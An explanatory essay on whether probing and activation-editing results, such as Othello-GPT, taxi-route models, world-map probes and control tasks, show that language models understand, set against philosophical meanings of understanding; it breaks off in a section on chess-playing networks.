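# What Probing and Intervention Results Do and Do Not Establish About Understanding in Language Models

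## The dispute and the terms it turns on

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal settings until its predictions improve. They do not write rules of grammar or facts about the world into it, so nobody knows in advance what will form inside. Researchers can read board positions, street maps and other structured information out of a network's internal activity, and they can alter that activity and watch the output change. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether any of this shows that language models understand, and much of the disagreement is about what "understand" means.

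The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), argued that language models do understand the world to a degree. His main evidence was Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data did not include the rules or the layout of the eight-by-eight board, but Li's team could recover the current position from the network's internal activity. Ng took this to show that the network had formed a model of the game instead of copying the statistics of its training data. He had little doubt that large language models also build models of the world from human text, and he thought these world models were complex enough to say that "to some extent, they do understand the world." Geoffrey Hinton, by Ng's account, agreed.

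The evidence for this weakens with each step of the argument. The Othello experiments bear directly on the claim that one small network tracks one board. To extend the claim to large models, Ng had only the observation that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English will also follow them in other languages, which he found hard to explain otherwise. No experiment supports the step from "has a model of the world" to "understands the world". Ng acknowledged this, writing that no widely agreed scientific test for understanding exists and that the question therefore belongs to philosophy.

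Li was more cautious about his own result. In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient, he compared the network to a crow that overhears games of Othello through a window and lays out the position in birdseed, and he expressly declined to say whether the crow understands what it hears. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) collects statements by other AI researchers who, like Ng, tie understanding to world models. They usually argue by analogy with people, who seem to understand things by using mental models of them.

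The dispute draws on two older positions in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by the job it does, so if a machine's internal states do the job of understanding, denying that it understands is prejudice about what it is made of. Others, following John Searle, the philosopher who devised the Chinese room thought experiment, reply that a computer only rearranges symbols according to their form, and that structure among symbols is not meaning, however closely it matches the world.

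In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that it matters whether a model understands, contrary to some people's view that only the quality of its output matters. They give the example of a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling patient. A benchmark score of 95% does not settle whether she should trust this particular diagnosis, because a model can reach that score through shortcuts that fail on unusual cases, and she asked because this case is unusual. She needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease works, and they argue that this is a question about understanding, whatever words she uses for it. They seem right about why the question matters, but the example leaves open which of the several things called understanding she needs the model to have.

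### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, the design behind GPT, Gemini and Claude. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how they work. The model receives text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words; in Othello-GPT, one token for each square) and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At first this vector does not depend on context, so "bank" gets the same one whether the sentence is about money or a river. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron. The attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, so that "water" and "mud" earlier in the sentence shift the vector for "bank" toward its riverside meaning. The multi-layer perceptron processes each token's vector separately,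 combining the information in it and adding associated facts learned in training.

Both parts add to the vector that enters the layer. If that vector is x, the vector that leaves is x + a + m, where a comes from the attention heads and m from the perceptron. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Queloz and Beckmann liken it to the table in a jury room where each day's panel of jurors leaves notes for the next. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities proportional to e^z. A program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

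A network's activations are the numbers in these vectors, together with the others it computes on the way. They differ with every input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed and determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. A position in a board game changes from move to move, so any network that tracks the position must do so in its activations.

Training a model to predict the next token does not determine how it arrives at its predictions. A program could complete "The best pet is a" by counting which words have followed that phrase before, or it could do something much more elaborate. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) object to treating "next-token prediction" or "matrix multiplication" as an explanation of how a model works, because these descriptions are true but leave out the mechanism.

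Most of the evidence about mechanism comes from two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small separate model that predicts some property from a network's activations. To build one for the location of a taxi, a researcher runs the network on many routes, records the activations at some layer, labels each record with the true location, and trains the probe to predict the location from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new routes, this shows that the activations contain information about the location. An intervention is a change the researcher makes to the activations while the network is processing an input. The researcher changes only one thing and compares the output with the output without the change. An intervention that removes a component or a direction from the activations is called an ablation.

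### Words from philosophy

Gupta and Pruthi use "world model" to mean internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. A probe that recovers the current board meets only part of this definition, because it has found the states but not the rules.

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by form alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* illustrates this with Alan Turing's "paper machine", a chess program written in plain English for a person to carry out by hand. Someone who had never heard of chess could follow it and write down "N-KB3" at the right moment. Semantics is the meaning of symbols, including what they refer to. The content of a word or an internal state is what it is about. In the chess example, the symbols have content for people who read them as moves. Philosophers dispute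 whether they have any for the person following the program, or for the whole system.

Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes this role as the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. Pain, for instance, would be the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing and a wish for it to stop. On this view, a silicon creature could be in pain, but it does not follow that any particular machine is. A functionalist can also deny that a given language model understands, by arguing that nothing in it plays the required role.

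### Four meanings of "understanding"

Sometimes "the model understands French" means only that the model does well at tasks that people who understand French can do. Tests of behaviour bear on this directly, but a test score can overstate or understate the ability behind it. Millière and Buckner recount how GPT-3 matched nine-year-old children on standard stories about false beliefs, and how language models then did markedly worse after another researcher made small changes to the stories. They add that a model's errors do not always prove that it lacks an ability, just as people can stumble over sentences they are competent to parse.

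Epistemologists more often mean a grasp of how the things in a domain are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with knowledge, which can come in isolated bits. A person can know that it is raining and have no idea why. Gupta and Pruthi argue that even an accurate world model can fall short of such a grasp. They borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a network of dominoes computes whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one domino never falls. An observer who tracks every domino can explain that it stayed up because its neighbours never fell. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, but that fact is not in the record of which dominoes fell. A defender of world models could add "641 is prime" to the list of states. Gupta and Pruthi reply that this adds the understanding by hand. Their reply is fair if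 the definition of a world model is loose enough to admit anything, but it would be less fair if researchers found such a state in a network that nobody had built to contain it.

Understanding can also mean that one's words and thoughts refer to things. On this view, a program might correctly connect "hamburger" with "bun", "restaurant" and "eat" and still not know what a hamburger is. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential meaning, which comes from a word's connections with other words, from referential meaning, which comes from its connection with the thing it refers to. He sorts the standard positions on language models partly by which of these kinds of meaning their proponents attribute to the models.

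People also associate understanding with a feeling, the sense that something has clicked. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, holds that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. Conspiracy theorists are good evidence that it is not sufficient, since they often have the feeling without the understanding. Searle, though, came to tie understanding closely to consciousness, and anyone who follows him will hold that a machine without experience does not understand, whatever else it can do.

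Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of understanding that would settle the dispute. Gupta and Pruthi refuse to offer one because they think it would make the discussion seem more precise than it is. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so anyone who claims that there is understanding must at least specify both.

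### Five claims about a taxi

A good deal of ground lies between "the board is in there" and "it understands the game". A model of taxi rides makes the steps easier to see. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each one an origin, a destination and a string of turns such as N, NW and SW. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later examined the internal workings of one of these models, which they call TaxiGPT. About the taxi's location one might claim, in rising order of strength:

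1. It is *readable*: an outside observer can recover it from the activations.
2. The model *uses* it: the location in the activations affects the next turn.
3. The model uses it *widely and reliably*, on unfamiliar journeys and for different purposes.
4. The internal state is *about something beyond text*, namely a place in Manhattan.
5. Having such states *amounts to understanding*.

A probe or a similar readout is enough to show that the location is readable. Beckmann and colleagues' best method, which uses differences between average activations, decoded 99.6% of the intersections at layer 18 of 48 with at least 90% accuracy on fresh data. However, readability does not show that the model uses the location. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, an observer could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that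 the pond uses it.

To show that a model uses the information it encodes, a researcher has to intervene on that information. Beckmann and colleagues shifted the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination and checked whether the model's next move would reach the destination from there. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, it did so on at least one ride. This is a weak standard, because with enough rides some hits will occur by chance. The stronger evidence is that when the model favored an illegal turn, strengthening the signal for the taxi's true location removed much of that turn's probability.

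Showing that a model uses a representation widely and reliably requires testing it on other tasks, odd inputs, and conditions that were rare in training. Use in one task may not carry over to another, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that activations count as representing a property only relative to a particular task. TaxiGPT was trained on rides that began 9 moves from their destination. When the distance rose to a median of 32 moves, the location signal sometimes weakened, the activations for a wrong intersection interfered, and the model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides, even though it still contained an accurate map. Queloz and Beckmann reserve "understanding" for sound mechanisms that the model recruits reliably and that control its output, so for them this kind of failure bears on whether the word applies.

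The evidence for the claim that the state is about Manhattan is of a different kind. TaxiGPT's activations correspond structurally to the street plan, in that its internal states can be paired with intersections so that relations among the states mirror the streets between the intersections. But they would correspond equally well to another town with the same plan. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) accepts that correspondence alone is not enough to fix what a state is about, and argues that it could be if it played the right role in the system. Beckmann and colleagues see such a role in their shifted-taxi experiment. They call it exploitation, meaning that the system uses the correspondence in a way that explains its success. Whether exploitation is enough depends on a theory of content, which needs philosophical argument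 as well as facts about how the model acquired its states.

Whether all this amounts to understanding also depends on what the word means. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. If "understanding" means that use, Wu says, then Ng is right within the game of Othello. Many people, though, expect someone who understands one game to be able to pick up another. Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. No question about that layout can distinguish them, but when each receives a full set of reports about a new layout of the six places, one draws a new map and the other keeps the old one. Similarly, the fact that training produced a representation of the board in Othello-GPT does not show whether the finished network could work out a second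 game from examples. Testing that would require giving it the examples. Even success on that test would not count as understanding for someone who uses the word to mean felt experience.

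## Reading information out of a model with probes

The claim that information is readable from a model's activations rests mostly on probes. A researcher who wants to probe for parts of speech takes sentences in which linguists have marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and pairs the model's activations for each word, a vector h, with the correct label y. She then trains a classifier that computes

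softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a table of weights with one row for each label, and b holds one number for each label. To score a label, the classifier multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in that label's row, then adds up the products and the label's number in b. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only W and b, while the language model's weights stay fixed. For a quantity such as latitude, the researcher drops the softmax and fits Wh + b to the quantity directly.

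She scores the probe on held-out data, examples not used in training, to check whether it has found more than accidental patterns in its training examples. This check is needed because h has thousands of numbers in a large model, which gives the probe enough adjustable weights to fit such patterns.

This probe is linear, so it can only weight the numbers in h and add them. A more flexible probe, usually a small multi-layer perceptron (MLP), can also combine them in more complicated ways, which makes its success harder to interpret. Suppose a model's activations contained the length and width of a room but not its area. An MLP could learn to multiply the two and predict the area accurately, but the probe would have computed the area, not the model. A linear probe cannot multiply two of its inputs, so if it predicts the area well over a wide range of rooms, the model has probably already done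 the multiplication. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) includes this restriction in its definition, under which a network contains a world model only if some simple function, such as a linear one, can recover it.

Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* that researchers still disagree about whether to use simple probes or whichever probe performs best. The team used both kinds on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while it reasoned about how to cross a small grid. They tried to predict which of four moves the model favoured at each point in its reasoning. At the points their method selected, a linear probe reached 80% accuracy and an MLP 86%, against 25% for guessing. At randomly chosen points, the linear probe reached only 61%. A researcher whose probe fails may have chosen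 the wrong layer or the wrong word, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

### Places, dates and colours

In the best-known decoding study of a large model, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 models, which Meta had trained on text. They ran the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", through the models, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. They did the same for places within the United States and within New York City. They also fitted probes for three sets of dates: the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines.

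They scored the probes with R², which compares a probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. On held-out names, linear probes on the largest model (70 billion parameters) scored 0.911 for places worldwide and 0.835 for death years. They scored only 0.359 for places in New York City, most of which are obscure. MLP probes barely improved on the linear ones, with 0.926 for places worldwide and 0.839 for death years. The scores rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving it the name made little difference, which suggests that it retrieves a place's location whether or not it is asked to.

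Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own result, that Llama-2 might represent only which country each place is in, as a long list of yes-or-no features. A linear probe could then learn to add up these features, weighting each by its country's latitude, and would put every place at the centre of its country. The geographic information would then come from the probe's training rather than from the model. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and used them to predict the locations of places in that country. Their error measure, the share of other places whose predicted positions fell closer to the true location than the prediction for the place itself, rose from 0.071 to 0.164, where chance is 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the rest but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this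 weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, and acknowledged that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same pattern. They also found individual neurons in the model that tracked location or date, though nobody had trained those neurons on coordinates, so the probe's training cannot account for the whole pattern.

They concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had little doubt about the data but rejected the conclusion. He argued in *muddles about models* that finding correlates of space or time in a language model does not show that it has a causal, semantic model of them.

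Colour allows a similar comparison because psychologists have measured how people see it. In the colour space CIELAB, each colour is a point with coordinates for lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow, and the distance between two points roughly matches how different the colours look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this space with the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text. They used a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour chips.

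One of their tests needed no trained probe. For the 18 most common colour words, they calculated how similar each pair of words was inside the model and how similar the corresponding colours were in CIELAB, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means full agreement, BERT's best layer scored 0.26 when the words appeared in ordinary sentences. That is too high to be chance, but it is modest, and barely higher than the 0.23 for fastText, a set of fixed word vectors computed from which words appear near each other.

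Newer models do not match CIELAB much more closely. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using colour descriptions in several languages. Their measure of agreement with CIELAB, which differs from the one Abdou's team used, ranged from 0 to 0.2. It peaked in the early and middle layers and fell towards the output. Agreement between languages was higher, at 0.15 to 0.7, so the models seem to organise colour words in a way that is partly shared across languages but only faintly resembles human colour vision. Yet probes classified colours with 96.7% accuracy at the layers where agreement with CIELAB peaked. A probe can therefore read off labels accurately even when the model's internal geometry is quite unlike the one the labels come from.

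### Control tasks and selectivity

The main objection to probing is that the probe may learn the property from its training labels instead of finding it in the activations. A probe for parts of speech could learn to recognise the vector for "walk" and label it a verb. It would then be right most of the time even if the vector contained nothing about grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives this example and guards against the problem with a method that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019.

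Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave the probe a second job with meaningless labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a part of speech at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "walk" might count as an adverb in every sentence. The language model cannot have encoded these labels, because Hewitt and Liang made them up. A probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as

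selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model that predates the transformers now in use, with 45 possible labels. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. An MLP probe got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP looks slightly better on the real task alone, but its extra capacity gained it 0.1 points on grammar and 21.6 points on memorising random labels. When the researchers cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still got 97.2% of the real labels right, and its score on the random ones fell to 80.6%.

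Low selectivity shows that the MLP could have memorised the real labels, not that it did, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to the way Hewitt and Liang built theirs. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in the control task it always has the same label. A lookup table is therefore the best possible solution to the control task, and the two tasks differ in more than whether their labels are meaningful.

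For the colour study, Abdou and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a chip's CIELAB coordinates. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the chips, and they measured selectivity as the difference between the shares of variance the probe explained with the real and shuffled coordinates. Simple counts of which words occur near each other scored 0.70 to 0.72, close to the language models' top score of 0.78. The 0.78 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks beside the 0.26 from the comparison of rankings. The counts may have scored so high partly because of how the test represents a chip. A language model has no vector for a colour chip, so the researchers averaged the vectors of the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people used each. Neighbouring chips tend to get the same names, so their vectors are similar whatever the word vectors contain. Shuffling the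 coordinates also breaks this link between a chip's position and its vector, so the control cannot show how much of the score comes from it.

Memorising words is less of a risk in the study of places, because the probe has to locate names it has never seen. Learning random coordinates for "Fenway Park" would not help it locate "Riverside County". The risk in that study is that the probe assembles a map out of simpler features, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark described.

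Researchers can also use a probe that has almost nothing to learn. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial models from OpenAI, Google and others that turn a whole text into a single vector. They subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones to get a direction for time, then ranked other texts by how far their vectors lay along it. This put American presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019 in fairly accurate chronological order. Because they used no classifier, the order must come almost entirely from the vectors. The vectors may not encode anything like a timeline, though, since they could instead reflect the different people, wars and laws that speeches from 1990 and 2015 mention.

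### Untrained networks and what the input already contains

A probe can also score well because the property was easy to read from the text before the model processed it. To check for this, researchers probe a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's vectors for single words through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the result labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 96.6% on the second layer of the trained ELMo, so training the network to use context improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

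On the control task, the probe memorised random labels much more easily from the untrained network than from the trained layer (75.7% accuracy against 65.2%), so selectivity was lower for the untrained network (20.6 against 31.4). A random network scrambles its input but preserves the information the probe needs to recognise individual words, and a word's identity is usually enough to guess its part of speech. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the trained layer, which had more trouble recognising words, must have relied on something that training had produced. This is plausible but indirect, because they did not identify what the probe relied on.

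There is a general reason why untrained networks do so well. Let x be the text, h the activations that the network computes from it, and y the property. Write I(y; x) for the mutual information between y and x, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x)

whatever the network computes. This result, the data processing inequality, means that processing can lose information about y but can never add any. If the network loses nothing, then, as Hewitt and Liang point out, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from its activations. Li and colleagues draw the consequence that success with an unrestricted probe is largely a fact about the data. It shows that the text contained the information and that the network did not throw it away.

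A probe's R² can rise from one layer to the next even when the information does not, because R² does not measure mutual information. In the world map example, the name "Timbuktu" picks out one place, and anyone with an atlas can look up its coordinates. In the technical sense, the name therefore already contains the full information about the location, and no later layer can contain more. Yet Gurnee and Tegmark's scores rose steadily through the first half of the model. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) warns that probe scores can break the data processing rule, and that researchers should not treat them as amounts of information.

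From layer to layer, the information becomes more accessible to a simple readout. The letters of "Timbuktu" give no hint of its latitude, but by the middle layers, a rule that a researcher has fitted to other place names also works roughly for this one. The model must have drawn on what it learned in training to make this possible. The result therefore shows that the model has put the information into a convenient format, though accuracy is only a rough measure of this. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This score counts the effort of extracting the labels as well as the errors.

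### The same map from word associations

An untrained network is a weak comparison for judging what the model itself has contributed. Li and colleagues say that a network has learned a world model only if no equally simple function could have read it directly from the input. They point out that a table of word co-occurrences already contains a rough linear model of geography, and they say that more work is needed before Gurnee and Tegmark's map can be called learned.

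In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, with the same kind of probe and the same split into training and test data, but replaced the model's activations with static word vectors. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which words a word tends to appear near. Barenholtz represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words. Although no network processed the names, linear probes still predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

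Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish two towns with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. The table shows his results on held-out items that have such a vector, along with those for Llama-2-7B and for Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open language model.

| What the probe reads | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
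|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia on places and Llama-2 on dates when scored by R², but Pythia's typical error on places, in kilometres, is half as large as theirs. The comparison also favours the article vectors in two ways. Each vector is already tied to a specific place, which a language model has to work out from the name, and the vectors' developers trained them on Wikipedia, the source of the places. Barenholtz acknowledges both advantages and claims only that word associations are enough to produce most of the probe's success.

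He then looked at what the language models' advantage consisted of. Guessing the average position of the places in each country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. So a high R² on a world map requires hardly any geography below the level of countries, as Gurnee and Tegmark had worried. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35, although for GloVe it was close to zero. The pattern was even stronger for year of death, where the probes placed people in roughly the right century but could hardly order them within it.

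One of his results favours the language model. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from country membership, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe ordered places within their countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the GloVe vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains some geographic information that is finer than country membership and that these word vectors lack, though it might only be which province each place is in, rather than where the place lies on a map.

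Barenholtz also held out whole continents, which is a harder test than holding out countries. Probes on every set of vectors he tried, including Llama-2's, then did worse than guessing the average. A probe trained without American places would probably fail even if the model's arrangement of the Americas were excellent, because it could not learn how that arrangement converts into degrees of longitude. Still, the result means that success on held-out names depends on training on other names from the same part of the world.

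Researchers have also used probes to argue that models represent pain and emotion, and Barenholtz applied the same comparison there. Given one sentence about pain and one control sentence, averaged word vectors ranked the painful one higher 85 to 88% of the time, compared with 91 to 100% for 25 language models. The word vectors were much less accurate at separating pain from intense pleasure, at 66 to 71%, while the language models made that distinction in every case. These results suggest that a decoding score means little until someone has run the same probe on word vectors. They don't settle what much larger models contain, because his largest model had 7 billion parameters.

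### Readable and used

A probe could pass all of these checks and still find something the model does not use. Li and colleagues describe how this could happen. Suppose the activations at one layer fall into two blocks. The first contains an accurate map, but all the later layers use only the second. A probe on the whole layer will find the map, yet erasing the map would not change the output.

Gurnee and Tegmark recovered a flat map with probes trained to predict latitude and longitude. The post *There is a globe in your LLM* asks whether models use a globe instead, since a globe is better for thinking about distances. Probes trained to predict each landmark's position in three dimensions did recover a globe. Each picture matches the labels its probes were trained on. The results show that both can be read from a model's activations to a fair approximation, but only an intervention could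 show whether the model calculates with either.

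## Editing the internal state of small models trained on games and programs

The most thorough tests of whether a network uses the information a probe reads from it come from small networks trained on board games, mazes and simple programs. In these settings, researchers can work out exactly how an edit to the network's internal state should change its output.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a game for two players on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change several squares, and a disc may change colour many times during a game, so anyone who has only the list of moves has to work out the colours.

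In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer from random weights on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on tournament games, of which they had about 140,000.

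They then tested whether the network's top-rated move was legal. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the tournament version 5.17%, and an untrained network 93.29%. To check that the network had not simply memorised games, they retrained it without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

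Next they trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. MLP probes misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer, against 26.2% for an untrained network. Linear probes misclassified 20.4% at best. Probes on the untrained network still got about three quarters of the squares right because that network, like the untrained ELMo, preserves what was in its input, and a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its name is in the list of moves. About 47% of the squares in these positions were occupied, so a probe that identified the occupied squares but guessed their colours at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. This is close to the untrained network's error, so training mostly added information about the colours.

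### One edit, step by step

The opening of an Othello game illustrates the edit. White starts with discs on D5 and E4, and Black with discs on D4 and E5. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White now has three legal moves: C4, C6 and E6. A researcher wants to edit the network's internal state so that it responds as if D5 were still white. The rules would then allow five moves: B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. C6 would be illegal because it would no longer trap a black disc on D5.

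1. She runs the network on the moves so far and stops at the fourth layer. Let x be the residual stream at the most recent move. The probe reads D5 from x as black.
2. She specifies a target board B′, which is the same as the real one except that D5 is white.
3. She calculates a loss L, a number that is large when the probe's reading of x disagrees with B′. She then changes x in small steps that reduce the loss, x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α sets the size of the step. The weights of the network and the probe stay fixed. After enough steps, the probe reads D5 as white.
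4. She runs the next layer. In a longer game, this layer also draws on the vectors for earlier moves, which still carry information about the real position, and it can undo the edit. Li and colleagues show a case in which the flipped disc had changed back one layer later. She therefore repeats the edit at every layer up to the last.
5. She takes the network's top-scoring moves, as many as there are legal moves on B′ (here five), and compares them with the legal ones. Each illegal move on the list counts as an error, and so does each legal move missing from it. If the network listed C6 instead of B5, it would score two errors.

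Li's team did this for 1,000 target boards that can arise in legal play. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions scored against the same targets. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

The board in the illustration is unreachable because Black's first move always leaves exactly one white disc. A network that had stored move sequences and their legal continuations would have no entry to look up for such a board. The good results on unreachable boards are therefore strong evidence that the later layers compute legal moves from the edited vector. But each test changed only one square, so we can conclude little about boards that differ from real positions in many places.

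The edit works best in the middle layers. Very early layers do not yet represent the board reliably, and an edit to only the deepest layers leaves too few layers after it to compute the new moves.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Linear probes had failed, so Li's team concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and reached 99.6% accuracy with a linear probe. They replaced the labels black, white and empty with "mine", "yours" and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. With the old labels, their linear probes reached only about 75%.

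The network processes both players' moves, so a disc that is "mine" at one move is "theirs" at the next, unless it changes colour. To get from these labels to "black", a probe has to combine whether the disc is mine with whether it is Black's turn. The disc is black if both are true or both are false, and no weighted sum of the two facts can express that. An MLP can, so the original MLP probes were probably doing the conversion. The new labels also suit the task better, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "theirs".

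Nanda's team could then edit the board much more simply, by adding a multiple of the probe's direction p to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αp

Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per board, about the same as the older method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the older method. These results support the new labels independently of the probe's accuracy, because the later layers respond to these directions as the labels predict.

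A researcher who had tried only linear probes with black and white labels could easily have reported that the network had no map of the board. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The representation would look nonlinear to someone probing for distance and linear to someone probing for squared distance. However, a researcher who tries enough sets of labels may find one that fits by accident. Testing on new games and editing the network's internal state both help reduce this risk.

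Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few features out of a large set. They don't specify the features in advance, but they still have to decide afterwards what each one means. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, used one on Othello-GPT and found features for the edges and corners of the board in the first layer. They also found features that seemed to track discs that can never change colour again. These varied from one training run to another, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that they may track something simpler, such as edge squares.

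### A board the network does not use

A probe can accurately read information from a layer where editing that information does not change the model's predictions. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. They then replaced the activations at a single layer with activations that corresponded to a different board. In the eight-layer network, edits to the middle layers changed the predictions as intended, but edits to the last two had no effect, although a linear probe read 99.5% of squares correctly there.

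The one-layer network played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a probe could recover much of the board from it, but editing the board representation did not change its moves either. This is not very surprising, because after its only layer the network converts the vector into scores with a linear step. Whether a move is legal is not a weighted sum of the colours of the squares, so the network could not compute legal moves from the board at that point. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the eight-layer network similarly uses the board in its middle layers, and that the board information still present at the end is no longer used.

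### Chess and mazes

The clearest Othello results came from networks trained on millions of random games. Editing had worked poorly on the network trained on human games, which raised the possibility that clear internal boards form only in artificial conditions. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this by training networks on 16 million chess games played by people online. The networks learned to predict the written record of each game one character at a time. The larger network, with 50 million parameters (adjustable weights), made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe correctly identified which of 13 possible contents each square had for 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

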